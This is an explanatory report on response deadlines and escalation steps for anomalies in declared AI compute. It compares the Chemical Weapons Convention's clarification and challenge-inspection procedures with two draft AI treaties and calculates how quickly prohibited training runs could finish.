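# Response deadlines and escalation steps for anomalies in declared AI compute

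## Declared AI compute and what counts as an anomaly

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights by running large amounts of data through the model and adjusting the weights a little after each batch. Inference is the use of the trained model to compute answers, with the weights fixed. Both run on the same specialised chips, usually thousands of them wired together in a data centre as a cluster. A government that wants to limit training but not inference therefore has to know what the chips are doing, not just how many there are.

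The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. Training compute, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define it for the European Commission's research centre, is the computation that goes into training a model, measured in FLOP. That total is a different quantity from a cluster's speed, which is FLOP per second. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula that links the two:

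Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful work. One Nvidia H100, the chip analysts commonly use for comparisons, peaks at 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Ten thousand H100s at 50% utilization do about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, they take a little over 23 days to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount of training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities".

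During a training run, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment, so that they don't lose the whole run if it crashes. Inspectors can use these checkpoints as evidence of the run.

### What a state would declare

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, divides declarations into ownership and use. The ownership part would cover the large clusters a state's companies and agencies hold, perhaps as a register listing each chip and its site. The use part would cover the workloads: the training code and data, the resulting weights, intermediate results such as checkpoints, and records of how heavily the chips were used. A verifier can calculate the size of each training run from this information. Only operators with thousands of high-end chips would have to report, so universities and small firms would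 be exempt. "Declared compute" below means both the chips and the work done on them.

Declaring how compute is used is much more sensitive than declaring who owns it. Weights and algorithms are an AI company's main property, so Baker and colleagues propose that operators report use through technology that lets a verifier run agreed tests without seeing the contents. They think ownership is easier to disclose, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

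As of late 2026, no agreement in force obliges states to declare their AI compute to one another. The EU AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission when a model crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP training threshold, but this duty does not apply to states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes international reporting of large training runs as a model under discussion. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight schemes for international control, all of them proposals. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that the political will to implement it does not yet exist. The verification technology is also unfinished. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot yet verify rules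 on data-centre computation but could after about five years of serious effort. The AI procedures discussed below are therefore all proposals, and the treaties that have put such procedures into practice come from other fields.

### What verification has to establish

Baker and colleagues start from the International Atomic Energy Agency's principle that declarations of nuclear material should be both correct and complete. For AI compute, they would have a verifier check that declared workloads ran as described, that declared clusters did no undeclared large-scale work, and that no large undeclared clusters exist. The verifier would also check whether the workloads themselves were allowed, because an operator can truthfully declare a workload that breaks a rule. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so the system is roughly as strong as that check.

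An anomaly in declared compute raises doubt about whether the declared workloads are accurate or whether the declared clusters are also running other work. Hidden clusters are a separate and large problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Of the remainder, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Finding those chips depends on satellites, informants and sales records. A clarification procedure starts later, once a site is registered and instruments are producing readings that can be queried.

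### Four kinds of anomaly

An anomaly is a mismatch between a declaration and what monitoring shows. It does not imply guilt, because an honest operator can produce any of the four kinds described here.

The simplest anomaly is a chip count that does not match the register. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech check that governments could begin at once, given access, in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Suppose the register lists 10,000 chips and the inspectors find 9,700. The missing 300 may have gone back to the manufacturer with faults, a clerk may have entered a delivery that has not yet arrived, or someone may have moved the chips to an undeclared site. Three hundred chips cannot train much by themselves, but Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training,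 in which separate sites work on one model, could let several modest data centres carry out a large run together. Small shortfalls at many sites are therefore worth adding up. A surplus is also an anomaly. Baker and colleagues would strictly classify undeclared chips inside a known data centre as hidden clusters, but inspectors would ask the state much the same question.

Power and network readings that do not fit the declared workload need more interpretation. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply line of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of its activity. He fitted a model only to the permitted work, inference and idling, so that anything unlike it would raise an alarm. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and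 raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The result is strong, but it covers only one chip, a small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector. If the same false-alarm rate held separately for each of 10,000 chips, a site would produce some 27,000 alarms a day, and no secretariat could raise each one with a foreign ministry. The rate is based on a single event, which is weak evidence, and a working system would surely pool its alarms.

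Kimpson also shows that an honest operator can trigger an alarm. The monitor compares current readings with a reference recording of declared work. If an operator declares both inference and idle time, but the inspectors record only text generation, the monitor stays in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sits idle. Coarser power readings are ambiguous in another way. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling.

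In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every network line between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of all traffic that changes if the contents change but does not disclose them. The operator would keep the data, and the verifier would later pick hashes and have the corresponding data sent to a secure facility for checking. The researchers calculate that 3,200 random challenges would expose misreporting of one record in a thousand with 96% probability. A record that does not match its hash may indicate a storage fault, or that the results of an undeclared workload left the data centre.

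Unexplained chip-hours are probably the anomaly that honest operators will produce most often, because the method builds it in. Electricity meters give the hours during which chips were active. The verifier then works out how many hours the declared work should have needed:

Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

What Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting aims to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation, so some can remain unexplained. The difficulty is deciding what utilization to assume, because Baker and colleagues put the real figure anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and engineering. If the verifier assumes too low a figure, an efficient operator has spare chip-hours that it could use for undeclared work, but if the assumed figure is high, an ordinary operator cannot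 account for all of its chip-hours.

In a hypothetical case, 10,000 H100s active for thirty days log 7.2 million chip-hours. The verifier assumes 50% utilization, but the operator honestly reached only 35%, so the declared work accounts for 5.04 million chip-hours and leaves 2.16 million unexplained. At 50% utilization, those unexplained hours would be enough for a training run of about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An operator that did reach 50% and spent the 2.16 million hours on an undeclared run of that size would show the same metered totals. Baker and colleagues suggest more realistic utilization estimates, or technical help for operators who fall short of them. They also note that some services have good reason to be inefficient, since fast answers can reduce throughput.

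The remaining kind of anomaly appears when a verifier reruns a declared workload and gets a different result. For training, the verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random and uses the declared code and data to repeat the training between them on a cluster that both sides trust. If the declaration is true, the rerun should produce a result close to the later checkpoint, but it may not match exactly. Computers round their numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can change the last digits, and chips working in parallel do not always add in the same order. Some models also route a query differently depending on which other queries arrive with it.

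For inference, Baker and colleagues think operators could remove these differences by recording random seeds, keeping batches intact and using whole-number arithmetic. For training, a verifier may have to model the ordinary variation and check whether the observed gap exceeds it. In some experiments they cite, the hardware's random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, but they say the tests have been limited. A large gap could mean that the record was fabricated, for example by presenting pieces of different runs as one.

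### Mismatch, explanation and violation

Readings that do not match a state's declaration do not prove that the state has broken the agreement. The state may be complying even if it cannot explain the mismatch, and it may have broken the agreement even if its explanation is plausible.

In the example of the 2.16 million chip-hours, technical staff can use meter readings and a formula to settle whether a mismatch exists, and they may find that their own assumption was wrong. Suppose the requested state, which has to explain the mismatch, answers that its engineers reached only 35% utilization. Whether this resolves the anomaly depends on evidence such as software logs from the period. The anomaly is closed if the logs support the answer and stays open if they are missing, though an open anomaly does not prove that a prohibited run took place.

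Suppose the state admits that it ran an undeclared training job. The admission accounts for every hour of compute in question, but its legal consequences depend on the size of the job and the wording of the agreement. A run below the training limit might breach only the duty to report, while a run above it breaches the main obligation. How completely a state explains an anomaly therefore doesn't determine whether it complied.

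Violations can also occur without a mismatch. For example, an operator might openly declare a forbidden workload and hope nobody notices. In Kimpson's experiments, when training was mixed into the reference recording, the monitor could not detect hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work. The absence of an alarm therefore does not show that a state has complied.

Baker and colleagues observe that parties could presume a substantive violation when a state refuses to answer, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The state could then be in breach even though nobody has shown that it trained anything.

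For ambiguous findings, the same authors list responses from least to most burdensome: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a precautionary pause of some or all clusters, and partial penalties. They set no deadlines for these responses. Deadlines would have to come from a clarification ladder, which is a fixed sequence of steps, each with a time limit, from the initial question to a formal finding.

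### Speed, vanishing evidence and the choice of judge

Those time limits are hard to set because training can progress quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer another state's question. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example needed 23 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and 100,000 chips at the same utilization would need less than two and a half days. Better sensors do little to shorten the overall delay. Kimpson's monitor reacts in seconds, but Baker and colleagues say that detecting an anomaly a few hours sooner may have limited value if requests for clarification and political deliberation take days.

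Evidence can disappear before an anomaly is resolved. An operator can delete checkpoints, logs and stored traffic, either in bad faith or as routine housekeeping. Privacy is another reason to delete data. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive user data only briefly, perhaps for days, when nothing looks wrong. The network scheme of Cankaya and colleagues works only as long as the operator keeps the data behind each hash. Once the data are gone, the hash still shows that some traffic passed at a certain time, but no one can establish what it was.

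Someone must then decide whether the answer is good enough. Baker and colleagues leave open which organisation should verify compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. With AI compute, the state asked to explain an anomaly would hold most of the logs and employ the engineers who can interpret them, and the state asking may be its closest competitor in AI. An agreement would have to specify who can declare an explanation insufficient and what that body may order while the chips are still running.

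## The Chemical Weapons Convention's steps, day by day

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans states from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. It has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states, which run it through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. All members sit in the Conference of the States Parties, the highest body. The Conference elects 41 members to an Executive Council, which handles compliance from day to day. A Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, employs the inspectors and reports facts to both bodies.

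Article IX applies when one member doubts that another is complying. Its text, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* page, contains two procedures. Paragraphs 2 to 7 cover questions and answers, and paragraphs 8 to 25 cover challenge inspections, in which inspectors go to a suspect site at short notice. A state does not have to begin or finish the first procedure before using the second.

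### Two answers in 22 days

Suppose the requesting state questions the requested state directly on day 0. The requested state must answer "as soon as possible", and no later than day 10. If the answer is unconvincing, the requesting state can ask the Executive Council to obtain clarification. The Council has 24 hours to forward the request through the Director-General. The requested state then has ten days from receipt to reply, and the Council has another 24 hours to pass the reply back. If the requesting state turns to the Council on day 10 and every step takes the full time allowed, it receives the second answer on day 22.

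A state can also skip the direct question and go straight to the Council, in which case it has an answer by day 12. Under paragraph 2, states "should, whenever possible" first try to settle a doubt between themselves, but this is a recommendation, whereas the ten-day limit on the reply is binding.

| Step | Time limit in Article IX | Latest day, asking directly first | Latest day, going straight to the Council |
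|---|---|---|---|
| Requested state answers the requesting state | 10 days after the request | 10 | – |
| Requesting state asks the Council | None (assumed: at once) | 10 | 0 |
| Council forwards the request | 24 hours | 11 | 1 |
| Requested state answers the Council | 10 days after receipt | 21 | 11 |
| Council passes the answer back | 24 hours | 22 | 12 |
| Further clarification, expert report, special Council session | None | Open | Open |
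| Requesting state may seek a special session of the Conference | 60 days after the request to the Council, or sooner if it considers the matter urgent | 70 | 60 |

Asking another state directly is more discreet than going through the Council, because paragraph 6 requires the Council to tell all 193 members about any request it receives. A state that only wants information the Council already holds can request it under paragraph 3. A state under suspicion may also ask the Council to help clear up doubts about its own conduct. An AI agreement could include a similar provision, since an operator that notices a fault in its own meters has good reason to report it before anyone asks.

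The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example needed a little over 23 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the second answer could arrive when the run was almost complete. Two draft AI treaties cut the reply time to five days. The nuclear test ban, which deals with evidence that decays, also sets shorter deadlines.

### Steps without a time limit

After day 22, a requesting state that finds the answer inadequate may ask the Council under Article IX to obtain further clarification, but the treaty sets no deadline for it. One could argue that the ten-day limit applies again, since the Council is again putting a question to the same state, but a state that wanted to delay would surely point out that the provision on further clarification doesn't repeat the limit.

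The Council may also call on the Director-General to set up a group of experts from the Secretariat or, if it lacks suitable staff, from elsewhere. The group examines "all available information and data" and reports its findings to the Council. The group has no deadline either, and the provision gives it no right to enter a site or demand new records. If the requesting state is still dissatisfied, it may request a special session of the Council. States involved in the dispute may take part even if they have no seat on the Council. Article IX sets no deadline for opening the session or reaching a result.

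These gaps matter more because of how the Council has worked. It can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of its full membership, which is 28 votes out of 41. But *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) reports that for its first 15 years the Council decided essentially by consensus, and delayed or avoided decisions when consensus failed. Trapp, who advised the treaty's negotiators and then worked in the Secretariat for 13 years, cites observers who called this a "culture of deferral". He thinks it kept the membership together but was a poor way to deal with urgent matters.

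The treaty provides a way around a stalled Council. If the doubt remains 60 days after the request to the Council, the requesting state may seek a special session of the Conference. It may do so earlier if it believes the matter is urgent, without anyone else's agreement that it is. Under Article VIII of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a third of the members, or about 65 states, must support the request. The session must then open within 30 days unless the request specifies otherwise. A state that asked directly first and waited out the 60 days could therefore be at day 100 before the Conference met. With an urgent request, the state skips the 60 days but must still find supporters and wait for the session to open. The Conference, like the Council in its special session, may then recommend any measure it considers appropriate.

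### What an answer must contain

A state replying to a direct question has to give enough information to answer the doubt and explain how that information resolves it. Suppose a pesticide factory has bought more of a chemical than its declared output requires. The state could provide the purchase records as information, but its explanation would have to show where the surplus went, perhaps into storage, a second product or waste. In the earlier case of the unexplained chip-hours, the software logs would be the information, and a recalculation that accounts for all the hours would be the explanation.

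The requirement is useful because it prevents a state from handing over documents and leaving the requesting state to work out what they mean. But it expressly applies only to the direct exchange. For the reply through the Council, the text refers only to "the clarification". An AI agreement that copied Article IX would do well to apply the requirement to both kinds of reply.

Ten days also gives officials time to find out what happened. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, records one lesson that John Walker, a British official, drew from trial inspections at government sites, which was that hosts who don't know the answer to an inspector's question should look for it instead of giving an incomplete or wrong one. A foreign ministry with only a day to explain a discrepancy at a private company's plant may have to guess.

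The rules must also settle which state has to answer. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* reports that negotiators could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent developed by a company that it partly owns but that is located in another state. They resolved this by making each state responsible for whatever is in any place under its jurisdiction or control, regardless of who owns it, and for any chemical weapons the state owns elsewhere. On the same principle, a state would have to answer for a foreign company's data centre on its territory, even if the engineers and logs were abroad.

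### Who decides whether the answer is good enough

The requesting state judges whether the clarification is adequate. It may ask for more if it "deems" the clarification inadequate, and it may seek a special Council session if it "considers" the further clarification unsatisfactory. In the first round the Council only takes note of the answer and passes it on. The experts report facts. The Council in special session considers the matter and may recommend measures, but paragraphs 2 to 7 do not require anyone to rule on whether the explanation is sound or whether the state that gave it has broken the treaty.

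One merit of this arrangement is that neither the suspected state nor its friends on the Council can close the case by declaring the request answered. Its weakness is that a hostile state can go on rejecting sound explanations without penalty. Article IX provides for penalties only when a state abuses the right to request a challenge inspection, in which case the Council considers whether that state should bear some of the cost. The harm is limited because dissatisfaction entitles the requesting state only to the next step.

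Trapp calls the Convention relatively vague about who can make a formal finding and reports that the negotiators disagreed. Some held that each state should judge compliance for itself, while others expected the Council to do it. He infers from the voting rules that the Council can make one. Outside Article IX, the Council can ask a state to correct the problem within a set time and can recommend action to the Conference, which may restrict the state's rights under the Convention.

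Trapp also writes that technical findings can support such a judgment only if they bear directly on the legal question, come from accepted methods with known margins of error, and can be interpreted by agreed criteria. The OPCW has a network of laboratories for chemical samples that must regularly pass its proficiency tests. Experts investigating unexplained chip-hours would have no comparable basis for their findings yet, since the two sides would still be arguing about what utilization to assume.

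Only states can start these steps. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the Director-General told the Council that the Convention does not allow the Secretariat to initiate any investigation. Practice has been a little more flexible. In 2014 an earlier Director-General used his general authority to set up a fact-finding mission for Syria, with the Syrian government's consent. The rule would be awkward for AI compute, because the body that reads the meters would probably notice most anomalies first. If the agreement copied Article IX unchanged, that body would have to wait for a government to raise them.

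### Challenge inspections

A state that expects evasive answers can request a challenge inspection of any place, declared or not, under another member's jurisdiction or control. It sends the request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request must include the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the type and size of the site, the provisions that state may have broken, and the grounds for thinking so. The Director-General acknowledges receipt within an hour, checks that the request is complete and begins preparing for the inspection.

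The Council can then stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Stopping it takes the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31 out of 41, and neither the requesting nor the inspected state may vote. If both have seats, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them abstain or stay away. This is the opposite of how most international decisions work, because the inspection proceeds unless a very large majority objects.

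The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the point of entry, usually an airport. The next steps depend on the site. For the main classes of declared site, the state must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of its arrival in the country, and the briefing before access may last at most three hours. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* page has these rules, which form Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex.

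An undeclared site takes longer because the two sides may first have to agree on its perimeter. The state has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the location and up to 72 more to negotiate the perimeter. It must provide access inside the perimeter within 108 hours of the team's arrival. Counting the minimum notice, the state can have five days between learning of the inspection and letting anyone in.

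The inspection may last up to 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more. If the 84 hours start when the team gains access, a challenge inspection can take up to eight and a half days from notice to completion at an undeclared site, and just over five at a declared one. The team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. The inspected state receives a draft final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection, and the final report is due within 30 days of the end. Article IX then requires the Council to address whether non-compliance has occurred, which it never requires in the question-and-answer procedure.

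The extent of access is also negotiable. Under the Convention's "managed access" rules, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computer systems, provided that these have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is harmless. Walker concluded from the British trials that, with careful preparation, a host can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Inspectors at a chemical plant can learn a good deal from pipes, tanks and samples even when the computers are logged off. An AI agreement could not adopt this rule unchanged, because the computers are what inspectors would come to a data centre to examine.

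The team must arrive in "the minimum time possible" after the request, but no rule sets a number of hours. The workshop whose proceedings Tucker edited worked through a fictional case in which the United States delivers a request at 7:45 on a Monday morning. The Council meets at one in the afternoon and has until 7:45 that evening to object. The Secretariat wants to send 30 inspectors, but the two airlines serving the country have only ten seats each per flight, with one flight a day, and no charter aircraft is available for a week. Flying in the full team would therefore take at least two days.

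The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that at the end of May 2025, 28 years after the Convention took effect, 51 members had not designated a point of entry, 107 had provided no record of the radio frequencies inspectors could use, and 20 had given no adequate information about visas. The Director-General warned that such gaps could seriously affect a prompt response. Members of any agreement with deadlines in hours would need to settle these arrangements before the first anomaly.

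### The record of use

According to the same OPCW update, no state had requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025. The deadlines for these inspections have been tested only in exercises. Tucker notes that the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. Trapp writes that in Syria's case, governments seem to have feared the political risks of the formal procedures and relied on missions that Syria consented to. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain demanded an explanation from Russia but did not use the Article IX procedure. Trapp finds that quieter, cooperative methods worked reasonably well before the Syrian case, if sometimes slowly.

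### Why ten days may suit chemistry

Article IX gives no reason for choosing ten days. One plausible reason is that little evidence is usually lost by waiting, because much of the evidence of a chemical weapons programme is bulky and lasts. A production line is hard to remove in ten days without leaving signs of the removal. Part X lets inspectors take wipe, air, soil and effluent samples around a site. It also allows tests for listed chemicals and their breakdown products, so inspectors can still find traces of a chemical that has decayed.

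Syria, which joined the Convention in 2013, shows how long physical evidence can last. In 2025 the Secretariat postponed a visit to a military base there because it was unsafe, and advised the Syrian authorities to safeguard the undeclared items where they were. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, they found 14 large storage containers (OPCW, 2026). That May, AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported the discovery of dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at other sites. Because the Syrian authorities supported that search, the case is better evidence of how well such objects keep than of what a government does when it wants to hide them. In the introduction to the workshop proceedings, Tucker considers filled munitions an unlikely find in a challenge inspection and expects at most a pattern of discrepancies that strongly suggests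 a violation.

The Convention has a faster procedure for alleged use of chemical weapons. According to a factsheet by the International Peace Institute (2017), the Director-General should ideally send a team within 24 hours of a request. The team must submit a first report within 24 hours, a preliminary one within 72 hours and a final one within 30 days. The deadlines are probably short because victims need help and because traces of an attack, unlike a factory, can disappear quickly.

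Article IX does not require the requested state to keep records, leave equipment in place or stop the activity in question during the ten days it has to answer. The state may learn from the question what the other side suspects, and it could use those days to remove evidence. The Secretariat's request that the Syrians leave the items where they were was only advice. The Convention's main protection against a clean-up is surprise, since a state that fears one can skip the questions and ask for a challenge inspection.

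Part X then adds a limited safeguard at the site. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the inspected state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, recording may not start until 24 hours after the state learned of the inspection. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they keep their own logs, take photographs and video, and may check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or their private cars. These measures make it harder to remove precursor chemicals by vehicle. They would not stop a data centre operator from deleting checkpoints, or from copying them out over a network and then wiping the disks, and 12 hours' notice is ample time for either.

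## A five-day reply in two draft AI treaties, tested against training times

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with anything like today's techniques. The book's website has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose fifteen articles are meant to stop every state from building it. The drafters write that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and that their numbers are guesses. Their draft is useful because it adapts the Chemical Weapons Convention's question-and-answer procedure to AI and sets new deadlines for it.

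The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. It keeps most of the same articles and all of the same reply deadlines, but gives the decisions to different people. Researchers have started to build on it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, uses it as the reference text for working out how inspectors could check compliance with a ban on certain research.

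Both drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is further training of a model after its main run, but the drafts also apply the term to any training of a model that existed when the agreement took effect. States must report runs above 10²² FLOP before they start, and smaller runs need no approval. These limits are low. MIRI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit for a training run. Any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

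### From ten days to five

Under Article XI of the book's treaty, a state with a concern notifies the other state and, at the same time, informs the Director-General and Executive Council of a new International Superintelligence Agency. The notified state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If that doesn't resolve the concern, the state that raised it may ask the Council to help clarify and adjudicate it, and may request a challenge inspection.

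The drafters halved the Convention's ten days to five because digital developments can spread quickly, and in the book's commentary they add that "even this figure may need to be adjusted downward". They do not calculate how long a prohibited run would take, nor does MIRI's commentary, which repeats the passage.

The drafts save more than five days, because the Council can take up a case on day 5, while the Convention's second answer may not arrive until day 22. The Council knows of the concern from the start, so nobody spends time forwarding messages. The drawback is that a state must tell the whole Council even if it only wants to ask about a suspicious meter reading. Since many anomalies will have innocent causes, governments would probably make informal calls first, which have no deadline.

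The requested state "will acknowledge this notification within 36 hours, and provide clarification within 5 days", but the article needs to specify whether the five days begin with the notification or the acknowledgement. The notification is the more natural reading, but a state that wanted more time could count from the acknowledgement and claim up to six and a half days.

Neither draft sets any deadline after the reply. The Council may have its technical staff compile more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. MIRI's commentary calls the timeline "aggressive" and expresses hope that it is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they take what the drafts call Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. But the timeline covers only the reply, so a state that receives an evasive answer on day 5 would not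 know when to expect a ruling.

The book's treaty contains a rule that could fill this gap. When the Director-General proposes a change to technical definitions or safeguards, the Council has 24 hours to seek consensus and then votes. The rule is among the provisions on technical changes, so it probably doesn't apply to compliance disputes, but the drafters could easily extend it.

The drafts are clearer than the Convention about who makes the formal finding. If the Council determines that a state broke the agreement, it can require more monitoring, order the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The Convention requires a state to explain in a direct reply how its information resolves the concern, but neither draft does. A state could meet the five-day deadline by sending server logs without explaining what they show.

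### Orders to stop the chips

Unlike the Convention's question-and-answer procedure, both drafts include powers to stop the suspected activity, but these powers fit an unexplained anomaly poorly.

Under Article IV of the book's treaty, the Agency can order a pause of a training run, or of a whole class of runs, if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This power is part of the rules for reported runs, for which the Agency can ask for checkpoints and test the model. Two million unexplained chip-hours don't show a capability or behaviour, and there may be no model to test. Article IV also requires a state that discovers a run above the limits on its own territory to report and halt it. That helps when a company has deceived its government, but not when the government is responsible for the run.

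Article VII comes closer. If the Agency judges that current methods "cannot provide sufficient assurance" that chips are free of prohibited work, the state must power them off, and inspectors or instruments must keep checking that they stay off. The Agency need not show that anyone broke a rule. This would be a strong response to an operator who stalls, because the chips earn nothing until the question is settled. But the phrase "current verification methods" suggests that the article is meant for hardware that nobody yet knows how to monitor, not for one odd reading at a site that inspectors can normally monitor. The article also doesn't specify how much of a site must be powered off or how soon, so an honest operator with poor records could have a whole data centre shut down over a bookkeeping error.

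Challenge inspections have firmer rules. The Council in the book's treaty consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Eight of the 15 members can approve an inspection, and the suspected state may vote if it has a seat. Supporters therefore need a majority to start an inspection, whereas under the Convention opponents need votes to stop one. The book's treaty also sets no deadline for the vote. However, it lets the Agency's analysts bring a case before the Council, which only a government can do under the Convention.

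Once the Agency calls for the inspection, the state must grant access within 24 hours. The Convention allows up to 108 hours after the team's arrival for an undeclared site. During the 24 hours, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave it. Like the Convention's exit checks, these inspections don't cover data. Both the inspected state and the state that called for the inspection must approve the team, so the Agency would keep lists of acceptable inspectors in advance.

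The treaty caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one state, or about one every 18 days. The cap protects states from harassment, but once all 20 inspections have been used, a dishonest state knows it will face no more that year unless the Council raises the limit by majority vote. The cap matters less for declared compute, because Article VII already provides for continuous on-site monitoring, possibly with inspectors in the building. The Agency could save its challenge inspections for undeclared sites.

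### A Council of two

The Council in MIRI's agreement starts with two members, the United States and China, and can add others. All its "proactive" decisions require consensus, including approval of a challenge inspection, so either country could block an inspection of its own suspected data centres.

The veto covers more than inspections. A finding that a member broke the agreement is presumably a proactive decision too, so it would need the accused member's consent. Each Council member can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which replaces the Agency's secretariat, with no exception for orders to pause a run or power off chips. Read literally, the agreement lets a suspected state keep its own chips running. Enlarging the Council wouldn't help, because every new member would also have a veto.

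In exchange, the agreement gives both countries a great deal of information. Each runs its own verification effort, building on its intelligence services, and the technical body must give both countries everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. No reported run may start until on-site American and Chinese inspectors have approved it in writing. The book's treaty instead treats 30 days of silence from the Agency as approval, unless the Agency gives notice that it needs longer.

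For declared compute, this makes up for much of the veto. American analysts would see the same power and network readings as the technical body and might have a colleague on site, so blocking a challenge inspection would hide little from them. But the agreement also allows foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive facilities, and MIRI says military and intelligence data centres would likely qualify. An inspection at such a site, or at one missing from the register, could reveal something new, and the suspected state could block it.

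Independent verification also cannot replace a ruling. Even if the United States became certain that China had trained a prohibited model, it could not use the Council to make China answer more fully or stop. It could only apply outside pressure, such as sanctions, and then take Protective Actions, which require credible evidence but no prior vote. The Council reviews these actions only afterwards, again by consensus. MIRI hopes that states will wait for a ruling before using force, but in a dispute between the two founding members, the Council may never issue one.

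The majority vote in the book's treaty avoids this deadlock in principle, since the United States and China together hold only two of the 15 seats. But it is unclear whether either would sign a treaty that let eight other governments send inspectors into its most valuable data centres. MIRI expects powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests, so they would probably insist on a veto.

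MIRI mentions one way to bypass the Council, in a discussion of withdrawal from the agreement. The two governments could install switches in each other's clusters that allow either to shut them off permanently. This would settle any argument about who may order a stop, but a permanent shutdown is far too drastic a response to a meter reading that may have an innocent cause.

### How long a prohibited run takes

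The formula for training compute, rearranged, gives the time a run needs:

Training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

The calculations below assume 40% utilization, which is slightly more cautious than the 50% in the earlier examples and close to what developers achieve. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports sustained speeds of 382 to 415 trillion FLOP per second on each Nvidia GH200 chip. That is 39% to 42% of the 990 trillion that defines one H100-equivalent, the unit both drafts use for computing speed.

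Ten thousand H100-equivalents at 40% utilization perform 3.96 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 3.4 × 10²³ a day, and reach the drafts' 10²⁴ limit in 2.9 days. The table repeats the calculation for other cluster sizes and for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took that much compute and lists it as the largest known training run, though newer models may well have exceeded it.

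| Size of run | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training limit) | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (training limit) | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
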